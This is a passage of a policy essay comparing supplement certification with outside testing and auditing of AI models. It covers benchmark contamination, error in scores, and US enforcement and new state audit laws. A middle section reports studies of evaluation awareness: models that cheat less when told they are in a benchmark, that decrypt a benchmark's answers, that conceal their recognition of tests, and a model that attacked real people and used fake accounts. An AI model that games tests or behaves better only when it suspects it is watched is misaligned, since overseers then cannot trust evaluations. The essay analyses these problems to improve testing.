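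But waiting to test the finished model would leave earlier versions untested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It was preparing to take on that role, so it had an interest in the argument, but it is right about the order of events.

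### A coding test with public answers

Chemists can test magnesium with the same method for decades, but an AI test can become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability, with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before developers fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check the result.

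OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filtered out faulty ones. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the automatic tests rejected many correct repairs, and models had been trained on some of the problems.

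To investigate the first fault, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. A working fix that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

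OpenAI picked problems that had caused trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

To check for the second fault, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. This is called contamination, and it was probably unintentional, since the projects and their repairs are public and developers train models on public code.

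The two faults do not cancel out, even though bad tests lower scores and contamination raises them. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the unstated function name and pass, while an equally capable model that has never seen the repair fails. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but a buyer could not tell whether a gap of a few points between two models came from memorization or skill.

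Answers can also leak while a test is running. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the company's model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### How far a score can move

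A laboratory can state the error of a magnesium measurement, but AI scores often appear without one. Part of the error comes from the number of trials. If a model has a true success rate *p* on tasks of a certain kind and a tester draws *n* of them at random, the standard error of the score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily be 3.5 points too high or too low by luck. Tests of dangerous behaviour are often much smaller. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its hacking exercise in 21% of only 43 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

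The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to detect. A refund agent that makes forbidden payments 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 50 trials. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with about 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to contaminated supplement lots.

Running more trials doesn't help if the buyer will use different settings. Many models let the user choose an effort level, which controls how much computing the model spends on reasoning before it answers. A developer may publish the score at the highest level, while the company with the refund agent picks a low one to save money and respond faster. The wording of the prompt matters too, since a model asked to explain its decision may check an order more carefully than one asked for a yes or no.

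Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. Suppose an agent handles a difficult refund correctly 80% of the time. Given five attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A tester could report 80%, nearly 100% or 33% for the same agent, even without running many private tests and publishing the best. The 80% figure is the relevant one for customers who each get one attempt.

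The software around the model, which testers call a scaffold, also affects the score. The research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page warns that scores from before and after that date are hard to compare. Epoch also runs only the 484 problems that work on its own computers. Even careful developers can get such details wrong. Anthropic (2026) corrected its published account of one test because it had described a change in grading that the scored runs did not yet include.

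### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, has no counterpart in the chemical testing of supplements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also gives this figure.

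A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that is sure may behave as it would otherwise. The 96% also doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 considers this during ordinary work. If it does so nearly everywhere, its behaviour in tests may be quite a good guide to its behaviour in use.

Testers see little of how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose a refund agent suspects a test in 96% of test cases and makes a forbidden payment in 1% of those. Only four of every 100 test cases then show what it does when it does not suspect one.

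| Forbidden payments when it suspects nothing | Ordinary cases in which it suspects a test | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.4% | 8.2% |

*Illustrative figures.*

In 500 test cases, the agent in the first row would make about five forbidden payments and the other two about seven each, a difference too small to tell them apart. In ordinary use, the agent in the last row would make eight times as many forbidden payments as the agent in the first row.

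Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into an obvious shortcut, with and without one extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have read the sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, though it almost never cheated on most of the tasks designed to tempt it.

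Researchers can also directly change a model's awareness that it is being tested. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. The effect is not always large or general. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little, and its rates of bad behaviour stayed below those of two unaltered older models.

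A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent that mistakes a real customer for part of a test could do damage in ordinary use. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated.

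Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in that investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

Testers can't determine whether a model recognizes a test just by reading what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness in that activity were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*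 (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% figure whether to adjust the other safety results up or down.

### What software makes easier

A model is easier to test than a supplement in several ways. Testing a capsule destroys it, and the next capsule may come from a different lot. A developer can copy a model exactly, give it a version number, and supply the same file to the tester and every customer. If the developer keeps that version unchanged, there is no equivalent of an untested lot. The same file can still give different answers to the same question, because models usually generate words partly at random, but testers can measure that variation by repeating the question.

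Retesting is also quick, because many copies of the agent can take the test at the same time. At 50 cents a trial, the 3,000 trials needed to rule out a one-in-a-thousand failure rate would cost $1,500. Long programming tasks cost far more, which is partly why peralice tested only one added sentence. A tester can change a single line of a prompt and keep everything else the same, which is a cleaner experiment than most studies of supplements. Investigators can also replay an incident, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, whereas they can't have an athlete take the same contaminated pill again under slightly different conditions.

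Customers can use these advantages fully only if they can confirm which version they have. Anyone who downloads a model can compute a short code from the file, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the tested file. LMArena could correct the Llama 4 ranking within days because Meta had released the ordinary Maverick for download. A company that uses a model over the internet sees only the name the developer gives it and has to trust that the name still refers to the same file.

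### What better practice can fix

Most of the trouble with samples comes from poor record-keeping. A tester can publish the exact model version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and effort level, and the seller can promise to announce changes to any of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring for smaller ones, such as altered settings. Testers can mostly address error by running enough trials and reporting the range along with the score.

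Worn-out tests can also be fixed. OpenAI recommends that experts write new problems privately and that trained reviewers grade the answers. It switched to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination, though still some. But outsiders can't check private problems for mistakes like the missing function name, so someone independent would need to audit them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is the problem that needs new science. More realistic tests help, because inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured whether four models would sabotage safety research and how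 well they could tell evaluation from real use. But a more capable model may notice smaller inconsistencies, so testers may have to keep improving the simulation to keep it equally convincing.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals so that they can detect when it is aware of being tested but doesn't mention it, and test what happens when they suppress that awareness. Contracts can provide this access, but interpreting what the evaluators find is still a research problem. Suppressing one internal signal may change other behaviour or leave some of the awareness in place. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

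A more direct approach would be to compare test results with ordinary use. With customers' consent, the seller of the refund agent could have an auditor check a random sample of last month's payments to see whether forbidden ones were more common than in the test. This could reveal ordinary mistakes within weeks, but it would be much less useful for detecting a rare act such as sabotage, which the agent might attempt once in a million cases and might try to hide.

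## What happens when a claim or a certificate is false

Suppose the maker of the magnesium capsules puts 100 milligrams in each one, prints 200 on the label and adds a certification logo it never earned. This saves it $200,000 a year. If the maker has a 5% chance of getting caught each year, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to make cheating unprofitable, because 5% of $4 million is $200,000. If the chance were 50%, any penalty above $400,000 would be enough. The FTC collected $200,000 from TRUSTe and nothing from Evolv, so deterrence depends heavily on how often cheating is detected.

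### Inspections and warning letters

FDA is most likely to discover the shortfall at the factory. Its inspectors list apparent violations of the manufacturing rules on a Form 483, which they discuss with senior managers at the end of the visit. According to *Dietary supplement cGMPs (current good manufacturing practices)*, a guide from the trade association NPA, FDA encourages the company to reply in writing with a plan for fixing the problems. A company that ignores the problems may get a warning letter. FDA (2025) instructs its staff to send the most serious cases to a central enforcement office. The agency can then ask a court to seize products or halt production, but it generally cannot fine a supplement maker itself.

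In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FDA inspected 800 supplement facilities in the United States and abroad. It sent letters of noncompliance to 49.1% of them, or about 393, according to ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), which used FDA's results. ConsumerLab's *Results of FDA Audits of Dietary Supplement Manufacturing Facilities* (2026) explains that these letters were Form 483s. This form records what an inspector saw in the factory and can concern poor record-keeping as well as a contaminated product, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all supplements are bad.

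NPA writes that 500 to 600 inspections a year cover about 5% of known facilities, which implies 10,000 to 12,000 facilities in total. The 800 that FDA inspected in fiscal 2025 would then be about 7% or 8% of them. If FDA chose facilities at random at that rate, a factory would have about a two-thirds chance of going five years without an inspection. FDA does not choose at random, so a factory with a bad record is likely to be inspected sooner.

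Earlier inspections found problems at least as often. ConsumerLab's *70% of Dietary Supplement Company FDA Inspections Find Potential Manufacturing Violations* (2013) reports that FDA cited 444 of the 626 facilities it inspected over three years. In fiscal 2019, FDA cited 52% of the US facilities it inspected and 42% of the foreign ones (ConsumerLab (2020)). Factories may have improved since 2013, or FDA may have inspected a different mix of them.

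Even an inspection might not expose the magnesium maker. FDA mainly checks how a factory works, so an inspector would have to notice, for example, that the maker had bought too little magnesium for the number of bottles it filled. A laboratory test of one capsule would be quicker, but FDA's laboratories give routine samples the lowest priority.

A senior official has suggested that FDA might use data from established private audit programmes to plan its inspections, according to NutraIngredients' *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025). Inspectors could then spend more time at factories that nobody else audits. But a false audit would then do more damage, because it would keep inspectors away as well as mislead customers.

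FDA also has no complete list of the supplements on sale. Bills in 2022 and 2024 would have required makers to list every supplement with the agency, but Congress passed neither. *Mid-year 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a review of supplement regulation published in July, reports that no single event had fundamentally changed the rules, so Congress had probably not made listing mandatory by then.

### What a recall achieves

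Makers carry out most supplement recalls voluntarily, often after pressure from the FDA. Since 2011 the agency has been able to order a recall, but only if a food or supplement is likely to cause serious harm. A capsule containing a hidden drug might meet that test, but one with half the magnesium listed on its label would not.

Recalls don't reliably remove hidden drugs from the market either. In the study that Jagim and colleagues cite, two-thirds of the recalled products still contained banned drugs, although the researchers could test only those still on sale. Most products that FDA caught more than once contained a different drug the next time. Seeing that FDA has already acted against a product may therefore give a shopper false reassurance.

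### Lawsuits over labels and logos

The FTC handles most supplement advertising, while the FDA handles labels. If the magnesium maker also advertised its capsules as "independently certified", the FTC could order it to stop. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but each later breach of an order can cost the company more than $50,000.

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. In 2015, New York's attorney general told four large retailers to stop selling certain store-brand herbal supplements after DNA tests failed to find the listed plants in most of them. One of the retailers, GNC, agreed to add DNA tests of its plant ingredients. Critics of the state's tests said that processing can destroy a plant's DNA but leave the useful extract intact, so some of the products may have been sound. Prosecutors can make mistakes, as certifiers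 do, and a prosecutor who relies on a poor test can punish a seller whose product is sound.

Buyers can sue too. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $20 bottle, but a class action combines many small claims. If 100,000 customers each lost $10, the maker would face a claim for $1 million. A single competitor has more at stake than a single buyer. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company can sue a rival over a misleading food label even though FDA also regulates such labels.

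The certifier can also sue a maker that uses its logo without earning it. A certification mark is a trademark, and under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, a court can award up to $2 million for each type of product on which a seller wilfully counterfeits a mark. The certifier has a strong motive to sue, since each fake makes its real mark less valuable. This remedy doesn't apply to a maker that prints "quality tested" in a gold circle of its own design, because that maker hasn't copied a certifier's trademark.

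Honest sellers and buyers have fewer ways to punish a certifier that approves bad products. They or the FTC can ask the US trademark office to cancel a certification mark if its owner does not control how sellers use it. Injured buyers can sometimes sue. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal. She had to prove that the publisher had been careless and that she had relied on the seal. That would be difficult for someone who had taken weak magnesium for a month and noticed nothing.

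### The AI detector that was right 53% of the time

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found the tool was 53% accurate. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing. Even high accuracy on student essays would therefore have been poor evidence that the product would work for a customer checking blog posts.

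Under the final order, Workado may not make claims about how well an AI content detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. According to the FTC, it must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The company also had to submit compliance reports for three years (Dori, 2025, *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations*). The order included no fine, so a seller considering a similar claim could expect to keep the money it made before the FTC noticed.

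Outsiders could show fairly easily that Workado's claim was false because they could mark each of its tool's answers right or wrong. A tester needs only a few hundred texts of known origin to tell 98% accuracy from 53%. The FTC could learn that the number was wrong without seeing Workado's records, and outsiders can check many claims about other publicly available AI products in the same way.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

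An extremely small error rate is much harder to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a hallucination being a false statement that an AI makes up. The Texas attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals.

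To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If each check took a clinician five minutes, this would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 12 years for one person working full-time. The company would also need a definition of "severe", because a tester who counted only errors that injured a patient would get a much lower rate than one who counted every wrong drug dose.

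Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty and denied wrongdoing. For five years, it must explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how it was calculated. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. These terms are modest, but they address the main weakness of the original claim. A hospital that learns how Pieces counts errors can decide whether to rely on the number, and a rival or a journalist can try to reproduce it.

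### Federal policy on AI claims

The federal government has become more reluctant to restrict AI companies, but it still pursues false accuracy claims. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its earlier AI cases and seek to undo orders that unduly burdened innovation. That December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr over a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews.

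Rytr made a tool that other people could use to deceive, while Workado allegedly exaggerated what its own product could do. Cases like those against Evolv and IntelliVision, which the FTC's previous leadership brought, also concerned companies' claims about their own products. The FTC finalised the Workado order in August 2025, a month after the White House published its plan, so a developer would be unwise to assume that it can now advertise an invented test score.

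No AI certifier was punished in any of these cases. When TRUSTe failed to check websites properly, the FTC could act because TRUSTe itself had made false public statements about its checks. It would be harder to act against an AI auditor that writes a careless report but makes no public claims about its work. Another difficulty, illustrated by the accusations against Delve, is that a client may still want a report it suspects is worthless, and the client's customers see only the finished document.

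### What California's SB 813 does

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law lets the state designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them.

The law does not require a company to hire an IVO to develop, sell or use AI in California, and it creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard developed under it. It also states that California does not endorse any AI system, so if the seller of the refund agent advertised it as "approved by the State of California" after an IVO's audit, the claim would be false.

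California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for IVOs and the procedure for removing them. That is a deadline for the rules, so the first IVOs may come later. The agency's procedure has to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
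- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- other conduct that raises reasonable doubts about the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

An AI company may pay an IVO reasonable market rates for an assessment, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but it does not stop the company from choosing the IVO or from hiring a different one next year if it dislikes the report.

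Losing the designation is also the only punishment in the law, which sets no fines. That could be severe for an IVO with many clients who want the state's recognition, but it would matter little to an auditor whose clients don't care about it. Such an auditor could keep selling voluntary certificates without ever applying for the designation.

SB 813 also affects lawsuits after an accident. If the refund agent emptied a customer's account and the customer sued, the seller could cite an audit done under one of the standards identified through the law. The audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and the customer could reply that the auditor had never tested the kind of message that fooled the agent.

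An earlier draft would have given developers much more protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury happened, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers strong incentives both to get certified and to look for the easiest certifier, and the final version weakens both incentives.

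### A registry for AI auditors

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, at the same time. It requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the law when it describes it as banning unregistered people from conducting an AI audit. A certifier could still test the refund agent for a private badge without registering, provided the work was not an audit of compliance with California law. A registered auditor and an unregistered one could therefore sell documents that look much the same to a customer.

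The independence rules for covered audits are stricter than those in SB 813. An auditor may not check a system it helped design or run. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it, and someone who worked there on the matter under audit has to wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Under that rule, the public report on Evolv's scanner would have had to describe its limitations. The rule would not necessarily have required publication of the score for knives, because the auditor only has to give the report to the company.

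Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the state's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. If the state finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

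The registry could accidentally create a new badge, because auditors must show their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. The state's website must explain that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see the number in an advertisement may never read that explanation. They could misread the number as users misread the TRUSTe seal.

The scheme could also be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run it. The state may charge auditors up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and covered the whole amount, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a group of five safety researchers. The final law also gave the state new duties,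 such as issuing registration numbers, which could raise its costs, but the state could choose to charge auditors less than the full amount.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual outside audits of large developers of the most capable models. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

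Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in the safety of such models, but it does not need a licence. It has the right to see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR has had to negotiate for that kind of access.

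The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, mainly whether it has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follows it. The developer writes the plan and chooses its thresholds, so, as with an ISO 42001 certificate, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak plan. The auditor also assesses internal controls and recommends improvements, which gives it some room to comment on weaknesses.

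The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state may also receive only a redacted version. If a developer hid a damaging passage by falsely claiming it had to be kept secret, the attorney general would have to suspect this before asking a court for the missing text.

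The law bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to a large developer that skips its audit.

A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue just over the threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. With a 25% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $250,000, so a first false statement would be profitable whenever it was worth more than that. Releasing a model a month early could be worth far more. The publicity from a lawsuit might matter more to the company than the fine, especially if its customers or investors took the finding seriously.

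The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although general laws against fraud would still apply. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation or a serious danger, but it does not list auditors among those recipients. Korbak, who said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, would not clearly have been protected for those conversations.

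### Federal proposals

Congress may replace or override some of these state rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill before its final form, summarises a federal framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would require each covered developer to work with at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company, test its most capable models and publish a review. It could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it, as long as it protected confidential information.

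A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress leaked in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

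Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a slow or expensive licensing process might exclude some of the best. That is a reasonable argument against licences, but without them the government has no licence to revoke when an evaluator is careless. The evaluator's reputation could suffer, and it could perhaps lose a lawsuit, but a developer that wanted a careless evaluator could hire it again.

Illinois has tried to prepare for a federal law by agreeing to accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits that are at least about as strict. That offer would not help Illinois if Congress overrode its law. Newsom asked for strong national rules when he signed the California bills, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

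### The argument over official auditors

Supporters of SB 813, which the non-profit Fathom sponsored and several AI safety groups backed, argued that somebody has to check what companies keep secret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an example of what an outside check can find. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other airlines with its booking software, and an audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were slower or cost more, which a travel agent could not easily have seen from the screen.

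Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also argued that independent experts can update standards faster than legislators can rewrite laws. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he describes the bill as creating a voluntary framework that will ensure that verifiers have expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess.

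The software industry doubted that it would. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill sets few minimum qualifications. An applicant does not need a record of successful audits, accreditation from a recognised body or independent proof that its methods work. The state only has to consider whether the applicant has enough expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. The alliance warned that an official designation could still impress customers and courts. Its members would rather not face these audits, but the objection is sound, and critics made the same one about privacy seals with weak entry requirements. The agency could address it by setting demanding criteria.

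The alliance also predicted that the audits would not stay voluntary. If a court may consider an audit, companies may buy one as a precaution, and a company without one may look careless. The alliance asked the legislature to state that nobody could use a missing audit by itself to prove fault. The final law protects companies only from liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, so it remains partly unclear whether a missing audit could be used this way. This pressure is not obviously bad, since it could persuade careful companies to pay for a useful check, but it would be wasteful if the audits were poor.

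The alliance's third complaint was that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should measure. It preferred that companies assess their own risks using existing international standards. Self-assessment is cheaper, but the companies doing it have the most to gain from a good result.

Some civil-society groups share the concern about measurement but do not reach the same conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it cautions that building a test that measures what the assessor wants is "notoriously difficult", and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If the tests are unreliable, buyers could learn little from a certificate about how the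 product will behave, even if the state removed every dishonest auditor.

The Transparency Coalition, which supports official auditors, is more optimistic about what keeps them honest. It points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. Andersen's collapse is a powerful warning to auditors, but it is unusual. The main credit rating agencies survived their failures of 2008. An auditor's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the mistake and clients have another auditor to turn to. AI experts are scarce, so a developer might have few alternatives.

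In a 2026 law, Virginia asked a state commission to recommend how to license independent AI auditors. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Who can catch and punish whom

| | Supplements | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a false claim? | Anyone who pays a laboratory to test a bottle; FDA inspectors, at perhaps 7% or 8% of facilities a year | Anyone, if the claim concerns a public product and has a clear right answer; otherwise mostly employees and auditors with inside access |
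| Who can punish the seller? | FDA, usually through a court; the FTC; state attorneys general; buyers and competitors; a certifier whose mark the seller copied | The FTC; state attorneys general; buyers and competitors; a certifier, by withdrawing its certificate |
| Who can punish the certifier? | The FTC, if the certifier misleads the public; its accreditation body; courts, in some cases | The same, where an accreditation body exists; California, by removing an IVO or a registered auditor; accountancy boards, for accountants |
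| What is the likely penalty? | A Form 483 or a warning letter, and a recall if the product is dangerous; more if buyers or a certifier sue | An order to stop the claim and keep evidence, usually with no fine for a first offence; in Illinois, up to $1 million for a large developer's first false statement about catastrophic risk |

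## Retailers, sports leagues, insurers and public buyers that require a mark

A retailer can punish a supplement maker faster than the FDA can, by refusing to stock its products. No law requires a certification mark, but a maker that depends on one large retailer has little choice but to get one if that retailer demands it.

Such a demand changes which makers apply. In the earlier example, the careless maker went without a badge worth $50,000 a year because it would have had to spend $60,000 on improvements plus the $20,000 fee. Now suppose each maker earns $300,000 a year through a retailer that starts refusing products without the badge. The careless maker will then apply too, because it is worth spending $80,000 to keep $300,000.

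The requirement can therefore improve products whose makers would never have volunteered for testing. But shoppers can no longer use the badge to choose between bottles, because every bottle has it. They have to trust that the retailer chose a reliable one.

### CVS

The pharmacy chain CVS announced in 2017 that it would require outside testing of every vitamin and supplement it sold. By May 2019, 1,400 products from 152 brands had completed the process, according to CVS Health's *CVS Pharmacy Launches 'Tested to Be Trusted' Program for Vitamins and Supplements* (2019). A product qualified if it had NSF certification or the USP mark. Otherwise, NSF or Eurofins had to check that it contained the listed ingredients in the stated amounts, without harmful levels of certain contaminants. Makers paid for these tests, as Ducharme (2019) reports in *CVS Will Only Sell Supplements That Have Been Third-Party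 Tested for Safety*.

About 7% of the products failed, which is roughly 100 if the figure covers all 1,400 and fewer if it leaves out those that already had a mark. CVS removed some of them, and the makers of others changed the formula or the label. A maker whose capsules held 100 milligrams of magnesium could have kept them on the shelf by changing the label from 200 milligrams to 100. Shoppers would still have gained by knowing what they were buying.

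The 7% failure rate is far lower than the 82% of weight-loss products that Crawford and colleagues found to have inaccurate labels, but CVS also sold many ordinary vitamins. Its suppliers also had up to two years' notice, so some may have fixed or withdrawn weak products before anyone tested them, and the 7% would not include those improvements. In its announcement, CVS did not name the products that failed or say who had picked the samples. The company promised periodic retests and said it would test new products before selling them.

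### What Amazon accepts as proof

Amazon began asking supplement sellers for quality documents in 2020, but sellers could submit documents that proved very little. NutraIngredients' *NOW reveals new trick spotted on Amazon to deceive consumers* (2022) describes a brand whose posted certificates of analysis confirmed only the capsules' weight. Sellers might also forge certificates, which the head of an industry group told Montemarano, in *Amazon Supplement Policy Update*, was "probably a walk in the park".

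In April 2024, Amazon stopped accepting documents from supplement sellers and began requiring results directly from one of three approved verifiers (NSF, UL or Eurofins). A verifier could still accept a report from another accredited laboratory, including the seller's own, after checking it. Amazon hides the listing if the seller misses the deadline or the product fails.

Amazon's supplement policy calls for yearly outside verification of several things:

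- an accredited third party has certified that the factory follows good manufacturing practice;
- the product contains the ingredients on its label and no worrying contaminants;
- the label has the required information and makes no illegal claims;
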